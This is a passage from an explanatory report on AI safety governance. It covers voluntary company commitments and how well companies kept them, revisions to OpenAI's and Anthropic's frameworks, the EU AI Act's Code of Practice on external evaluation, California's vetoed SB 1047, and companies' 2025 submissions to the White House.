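That last promise is as strict as anything Altman or Amodei proposed to the Senate, except that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The wording on outside scrutiny is much weaker. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their own frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that no outsiders do.

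Neither set of commitments has a penalty for a breach. Under the Seoul text, a company that changes its approach should publish the change and its reasons. American consumer law forbids deceptive commercial claims, so a regulator might pursue a company that lied outright about its safety practices. But promises as vague as these would be hard to prove false.

### How far companies kept the White House promises

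The most thorough measurement is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

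| Company | When it signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% (probably 50%) |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
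| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53%. (The paper prints 36.7% for Adobe, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.)

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risk areas in the commitment. They were also the only companies to score a point for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) access to their models.

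The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the files that anyone would need to steal in order to run a model. Eleven companies got nothing, and the average was about 17%. (Another passage gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from public reporting, the companies hadn't agreed to publish evidence of compliance, and there are good reasons to keep some security practices secret. But every security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

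Other choices made the scores too generous. Companies that built no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

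The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, and the six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The commitments may have described what the leading developers were already doing. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review, based mainly on the companies' own answers, similarly found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or public reporting.

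Less evidence is available on the Seoul commitments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counted 20 signatories after more companies had joined. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 published frameworks in May 2025, so at least eight signatories had still not published one three months after the deadline. Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the commitments to check.

### Companies weaken their own frameworks

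A company can also rewrite its framework, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The revision also dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Two years earlier, Altman had suggested to senators that persuasion be one of two abilities that trigger licensing.

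Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

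Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

The argument is coherent, since a pause might achieve little if Anthropic's customers moved to a rival with worse safeguards. But Anthropic kept the pledge for the case in which it would lose least by pausing, and a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind and the company has the most to lose.

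It's debatable whether the change is compatible with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic gave public reasons for it, as the commitments require when a company's approach evolves. But the promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for a close race with competitors.

### Promises or law

Voluntary commitments take effect much faster than legislation. The White House commitments took effect as soon as the companies made them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

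Commitments also draw on the developers' expertise. In 2023 few officials could have written a useful test for whether a model helps with biological weapons. Companies could try different methods and drop those that failed, whereas a legislature that writes a test into a statute may need years to correct it. Wang and colleagues add that companies can follow one set of commitments in several countries and choose safety measures without thinking mainly about legal risk.

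The first argument against voluntary commitments is that no one enforces them. A company can sign and do nothing, or do part of what it promised and let the public assume it did the rest. Competition makes this worse. Suppose two developers have promised to delay any model that fails a safety test. If one delays for three months and the other launches, the careful company loses customers and the public still faces the danger. A law would impose the same delay on both, at least where it applies. When Anthropic explained why it dropped its pledge, it in effect admitted that competitive pressure is strong even on a company that takes the risks seriously.

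Paul Scharre, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the 2023 commitments a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation. Wang and colleagues would keep voluntary commitments but make them precise, fit them to each company's role, and have companies report afterwards on their actions. That would make broken promises easier to spot, although a company could still choose to break one and accept the embarrassment.

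Voluntary commitments have helped work out what good practice is, but the evidence gives much less reason to rely on them when they would be expensive to keep. Governments still find them attractive, and six technology companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The European Commission's original proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. It would ban a few uses and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was hard to classify this way because it has no single use. By 2022 lawmakers were considering whether to treat such systems as high-risk regardless of how they were used.

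OpenAI argued that they should not. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with several requests:

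- GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought that a separate duty to label AI-generated content was enough.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should escape the high-risk category.
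- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a lengthy official assessment.

The last request is easy to defend, since a developer that finds a dangerous flaw should not have to leave it in place for months. The others would have reduced OpenAI's duties, and several succeeded. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It had a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data.

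The documents don't show how much of this OpenAI caused. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to place the strictest duties on companies that chose a high-risk use, rather than on the developers of general-purpose models.

In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI's positions seem contradictory, but they can be defended as consistent because a company can want strict rules for the most powerful models and light ones for the rest. The white paper was about the products of 2022, while the licences Altman proposed were for much more capable future systems. OpenAI also told TIME that it had supported a separate category for foundation models.

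In its white paper, OpenAI described its measures against misuse at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that these measures should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but refused when lawmakers proposed to make them a legal minimum. In Washington, by contrast, Altman had asked for outside checks.

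### The push for codes of conduct, and the law that passed

In late 2023 the biggest threat to binding duties came from within Europe. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building general-purpose models. Like IBM in Washington, both wanted the law to regulate uses rather than models. They feared that heavy duties would make the American companies' lead permanent.

The governments of France, Germany and Italy took up much of this argument. In a joint paper in November 2023, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would have to publish information about each model. They would face no sanctions at first, but regulators could add some later if companies repeatedly broke the code. For frontier models, this would have made European law much like the White House commitments.

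The European Parliament's negotiators held out for duties in the law itself, and the deal in December 2023 largely gave them what they wanted. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of freely published models escape the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

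- Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Track serious incidents and report them.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

A developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, but doesn't need permission to release it. The EU therefore chose registration and legally enforceable duties over the licensing that Altman had asked for in Washington.

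Supporters of codes got part of what they wanted. The Act required officials to organise a voluntary code of practice that would spell out how developers could meet these broad duties, which would be mandatory.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it.

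Drafters and companies disagreed about whether outsiders had to test a model. The Act requires evaluation, but one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the legal text) mentions both internal and external testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, relied on that recital to argue that external assessment should be optional, and added that there were few qualified assessors and no settled way to judge their tests. The European policy research group interface wanted third-party assessment by default, arguing that a firm requirement would encourage new evaluators to enter the market.

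| Question | Lobbying paper | interface | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is external evaluation the default? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What if the company has enough experts of its own? | No need for outsiders | Still required | Still required |
| What if the model adds no risk compared with existing ones? | No need for outsiders | Still required | Exempt, if it meets the Code's test |
| What if no qualified evaluator is available? | No need for outsiders | Exempt after a four-week search | Exempt after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days |

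The final text is closer to interface's position, though it includes a second exemption. The Code calls an exempt model "similarly safe or safer". The developer compares it with a reference model, which must have gone through the Code's full risk process or been on the market before the Code was published. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible increases. The developer must also not foresee any new way for it to cause serious harm or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

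Tarn is the invented developer whose new model could find flaws in water plants' software. If Tarn later releases a smaller version that scores lower on hacking and has the same safeguards, it can probably skip external testing for that risk. It couldn't do so for a new flagship that was better at hacking, and would have to look for evaluators early. If no qualified evaluator came forward, Tarn could still release the model, but it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

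The Code is more specific about good testing than the White House or Seoul texts were. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators should get suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. For most risks, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing time. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

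The company still decides whether the model is safe enough. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and applies them. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has fixed the problem, even if its rivals are ahead. It sends the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

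A signatory also mostly checks its own compliance. At least once a year, it must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, and record any failures. The Code doesn't require an outside auditor to repeat that assessment, though it does require outsiders to test the signatory's most capable models.

### Who signed, and who refused

A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing offers a clearer way to show compliance and less paperwork, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, warn that following the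 Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission's April list had 28 names. By September eight of those had gone and one company had been added, none of them a leading frontier developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were absent from both lists, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments.

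Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He argued that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. The lobbying paper on the third draft contained a similar legal argument about external testing, which has some merit because the Act doesn't clearly require outside testers. But Meta had already promised external red-teaming in both the White House and Seoul commitments, whose details no regulator could enforce.

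xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety* reported its explanation: parts of the Act and the Code promoted safety, but others would harm innovation, and the copyright rules went too far. xAI must therefore find another way to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. It did accept the chapter with the external evaluation clause, so its objections were not to outside safety testing.

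OpenAI signed the whole Code and presents this as evidence of good faith. In its economic blueprint for Europe, OpenAI (2026) describes itself as the first US-based developer to sign. It also asks for continued "regulatory simplification", but doesn't specify there which safety duties, if any, it would remove.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models for its own evaluations and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act also lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

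These powers distinguish the Code from the promises companies made in Washington and Seoul. If a signatory skips external testing, the AI Office can ask why and examine how it searched for evaluators. A company that refused to sign still breaks the Act if it does no serious evaluation, and the Commission can fine it.

Much depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's judgement. When the safety chapter's chairs published the Code, they recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's compute threshold, rather than the handful they had in mind.

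## California's SB 1047, 2024: the first fight over compulsory audits

The EU mostly left companies to check their own compliance, but California's SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. Anthropic negotiated over it, OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

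### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the compute figures every year. The dollar figures would rise only with inflation.

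The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

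A developer had different duties at each stage:

- Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same ban applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.
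- Within 30 days of release, and every year afterwards, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance for the state attorney general.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, it had to report it to the attorney general.
- Every year from January 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor.

The bill's broad definition of an incident covered theft of a model, failure of an important safeguard and unrequested autonomous behaviour if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. A breach like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 might have qualified.

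The auditor would see unredacted documents, examine the company's internal controls and list any failures to comply. The developer would publish a redacted report, and the attorney general could demand the full one. This compliance audit was unusually demanding because the auditor would have to check every duty in the bill's main section, including the duty to take reasonable care, and so could not simply confirm that a company had followed a weak protocol. However, Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom that a developer would have to undergo the audit but would not have to adopt its recommendations.

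The attorney general could sue over any violation, but could fine a developer for breaching its safety duties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that cost $300 million, that would be $30 million and $90 million. The bill set separate penalties that required no proof of harm for some whistleblower violations, and for auditors and operators of large computing clusters that breached their duties.

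Under SB 1047, the attorney general could seek fines for breaches of the safety duties only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but could seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) without meeting that condition. Anthropic complained about this in its letter. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) overstates the limit by applying it to all lawsuits by the attorney general.

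Suppose Tarn, the invented developer whose model can find flaws in water plants' software, had spent $300 million on training compute. Under SB 1047, Tarn would have had to decide whether its safeguards reduced the risk of a major attack enough to make a launch reasonable. It could have launched without anyone's permission, but an attorney general who learned of the test result and thought the launch unlawful could have asked a court to stop it.

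### From a certificate of safety to an annual audit

Wiener's first version of the bill relied much more on certification by developers. The February 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have required a developer to consider, before training a model, whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so would certify this under penalty of perjury and be exempt from many of the other duties. Otherwise it could still train the model, but would have to follow a safety protocol and certify its compliance every year.

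The certificates would go to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would also issue safety standards, accredit private firms to certify that developers met them, and charge fees to cover its costs. Developers would have to conduct audits, but would use outside auditors only "as appropriate".

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a stricter role for auditors, which it described in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

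| | February | June proposal | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar in performance | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | From 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before release | From 2026, every year, with no certificate needed for release |
| What the safety protocol must provide | Reasonable assurance against critical harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
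| State body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, without the division |
| Court-ordered deletion of a model | Yes | Yes | Not listed among the remedies |

The June proposal came closest to requiring approval before release. A private auditor accredited by the state could have delayed a launch by refusing a certificate. No official would have had to clear a model, and the committee wrote that the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime. The final bill removed the auditor's power to delay a launch and moved the first audits two years earlier.

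The threat of perjury charges drew more protest than its probable effect warranted. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the claim that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and Brookings explains that a perjury conviction in California requires a wilful statement that the speaker knows to be false. The final bill dropped the perjury provision anyway and left in place the state's ordinary civil penalties for lying to the government.

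### What Anthropic asked for, and what it got

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it wanted. It proposed that developers publish a safety protocol and choose its contents themselves. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty about the protocol. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

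Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew how best to prevent a catastrophe, so state officials might require the wrong measures. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. The company said liability would give developers a reason to find out what worked.

Anthropic's July letter relied far more on penalties after harm occurs than Dario Amodei had in 2023, when he asked the Senate to require tests before release. He had warned then that the science of testing was immature, which partly explains the change.

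The comparison below sets Anthropic's list of requests against the final text.

| Request | Adopted? | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only the duty to have and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and action on imminent catastrophic risks | Partly | Limited fines for breaches of the safety duties in this way, roughly, but not injunctions |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes | One of four listed factors |
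| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency and a board |
| Drop uniform public prices for models and computing | Yes | No pricing rule |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No | Checks remained |
| Narrow whistleblower protection, and leave out contractors | No | Protected reports about any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; included contractors |
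| Demand less exact and repeatable accounts of tests | Partly | A more general testing procedure in the protocol, but records that outsiders could use to repeat tests |
| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before release | Yes | Exempted reasonable evaluation from the duties before release |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Yes | Civil penalties only |
| Exclude military operations from critical harms, and drop the catch-all category | No | Catch-all remained, with no general military exclusion |
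| Replace filings to the division with a published, redacted protocol | Yes | Published protocol, with a copy for the attorney general |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | $10 million and a compute threshold |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly | Neither appeared among the remedies |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No | 72 hours |

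Anthropic told Newsom on 21 August that the bill was halfway between the version the company had suggested and the original, which is a fair description. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that Wiener thought he had addressed the company's core concerns.

In the August letter, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. He thought its main benefit was that every large developer would have to have a safety protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had none, and nothing prevented the others from making misleading statements about theirs. He also expected that linking liability to the quality of a protocol would encourage research on reducing risk.

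His chief worry about audits was that the state could issue binding rules for auditors, who would then have to judge compliance with a standard as open-ended as reasonable care. Good rules could produce clear standards and a working audit profession, but bad ones could distract auditors from the bill's central safety duties. He didn't reject compulsory audits, and elsewhere in the letter he named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

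Anthropic later became more critical of SB 1047. In August 2024 it described the protocols the bill required as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies. When it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort.

### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Washington

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its opposition on the same day as Anthropic's second letter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them. He gave three main reasons:

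- Chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security. Federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and states that competed for the same few experts would weaken everyone.
- A "patchwork" of state laws would hold back innovation. A single federal framework would give companies certainty and help the United States lead on global standards.
- California might drive away engineers and companies, which would damage America's technological lead.

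States could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and build data centres and power plants.

Wiener replied that OpenAI didn't "criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That's slightly unfair, because Kwon had objected to enforcement by the attorney general and to the Board of Frontier Models, on the grounds that these were state bodies. But he didn't discuss the thresholds, the shutdown duty or the audits.

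OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is open to a charge of inconsistency. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits. Fifteen months later the company opposed the bill, which required audits but no licence. OpenAI had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks it couldn't reduce. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called his bill a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made.

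OpenAI's defence is reasonable up to a point. Altman had proposed a federal agency, and a company can consistently want one national licence without wanting fifty state ones. A state attorney general probably knows less about biological weapons than federal specialists do. The bill also went beyond the companies' promises by adding audits, fines and court orders.

The defence is weaker on the federal measures OpenAI supported instead. Kwon endorsed three bills in Congress. He said one backed the new federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one supported AI education. On that description, none would have required developers to pass a test, hire an auditor or get a licence. He also cited the voluntary commitments to the White House, but did not repeat Altman's request for a licensing agency.

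California's bill would also have interfered less with federal policy than the letter implied. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the state's audit rules to be consistent with that guidance. If Congress had later created the agency Altman proposed, federal law could have displaced the California law. OpenAI was consistent about which government should act, but much less consistent about how strict the rules should be or how soon they were needed.

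Anthropic accepted part of the argument for federal regulation but did not think California should wait for Congress. Amodei agreed that national security might in theory be best handled federally, but he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered Kwon's letter publicly. They had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and they wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when a real bill appeared. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position. In June, current and former employees of AI companies had argued in an open letter that such companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly committee quoted the letter.

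The threat that companies would leave California was the weakest part of OpenAI's case. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called it a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based. To avoid the law, a developer that left the state would also have to give up its customers there. Individual engineers could still move, but Kwon didn't estimate how many would.

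### Open models, other people's misuse and the size threshold

Google and Meta also sent Wiener their objections. Meta again had the most at stake in how the bill treated open models. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough to come under such a law, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill. He called it a tough decision and compared AI to other products that governments regulate because they may endanger the public.

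Defenders of open models were most worried about the shutdown duty. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would kill open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener changed the text, and the final version required a shutdown capability only for models and copies the developer controlled.

That removed an impossible requirement, but the duty of reasonable care still applied to the decision to publish. Brookings notes that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this and still published a dangerous model might have struggled to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care. The bill would have discouraged some open releases, though mainly those of models that could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe.

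Critics also objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and said a company would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. No version of the bill required such a guarantee. The earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" explicitly did not mean full certainty, and Wiener then replaced it with "reasonable care", which courts had applied in other fields for centuries. A developer also had a defence if its model had not materially contributed to the harm.

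Anthropic gave the fullest justification for holding developers partly responsible. It argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, so a court would be right not to blame the company. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse, which gives it some ability to prevent the misuse. The argument is strongest when users reach the model through the developer's own service, where the company can watch for abuse and improve its safeguards. It is weaker for a published model, although the developer still chooses whether to publish it.

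According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener told critics who feared for small companies that the bill was about "incredibly large and powerful models" that, as far as anyone knew, did not yet exist. He also addressed their concern by adding the $100 million cost test, which kept start-ups outside the bill even if falling prices let them afford 10^26 operations.

The bill's $100 million cost test protected small firms but made the law more likely to fail to cover dangerous models that were cheap to train. If computing became cheaper, a developer could train a model as powerful as those the bill originally covered for less than $100 million, and the law would not apply to it. The state could lower the compute threshold but not the dollar one. Newsom gave this kind of gap in coverage as his main reason for vetoing the bill.

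### The votes and the veto

The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. (Wiener's office had announced slightly different totals on each day: 49 to 15 and 29 to 9.)

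Some of the strongest political opposition came from Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress. Eight of them urged Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill informed. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments in a letter to the Assembly's speaker, but wrote that "substantial problems" remained.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

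- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a "false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, or more so.
- It took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.
- Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and should keep pace with them.

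The point about small models was sound, but it was a better argument for adding them to the law than for having no law on the largest ones. The second reason resembled IBM's preference for regulating uses, and had the same weakness with general-purpose models. The third was harder for Wiener to answer, because the evidence about catastrophic risk was still thin. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

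Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's argument about federal law. He wrote that California had a role in regulating the technology's national security risks, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he raised no specific objection to compulsory audits.

After the veto he asked a working group of experts for recommendations on frontier models, and its report informed SB 53 the following year.

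## 2025: companies oppose approval before release, and two state laws pass without audits

Soon after returning to the White House in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI. His officials then invited comments on a new AI Action Plan, which would prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta replied by the mid-March deadline. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, less than two years after Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

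### What the companies told the White House

In OpenAI's submission, head of global affairs Chris Lehane (2025) proposed that the Department of Commerce, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would offer secure places to test models, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, companies that took part would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Governor Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

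Lehane argued that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That number includes AI bills of every kind, but he asked for relief only on frontier model security, so it is a poor measure of how many conflicting rules OpenAI would have faced on that subject.

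Suppose that Tarn, the invented developer whose model can attack water plants, joined the partnership and let federal experts test the model. If the experts confirmed the danger, they could advise Tarn to wait, but the proposed partnership would not require it to. A state law like SB 1047 would no longer apply either.

Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supported federal testing where the government has special expertise, such as nuclear and biological weapons, but wanted it to be voluntary. It also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of tests and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own.

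This would save developers from repeating similar tests in every market, which matters because qualified evaluators are scarce. But other governments would be relying on an American system that developers could decline to join.

In a passage mainly about foreign rules, Google wrote that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers or end users misuse a model, because a developer often can't see how another company is using it. That argument is much weaker for Google's own chatbot, because Google can monitor how people use it.

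Anthropic (2025) asked for more government testing than either of the other two companies. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and give evaluators classified computing facilities. It also said developers "like Anthropic" should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence emerged that AI systems posed them.

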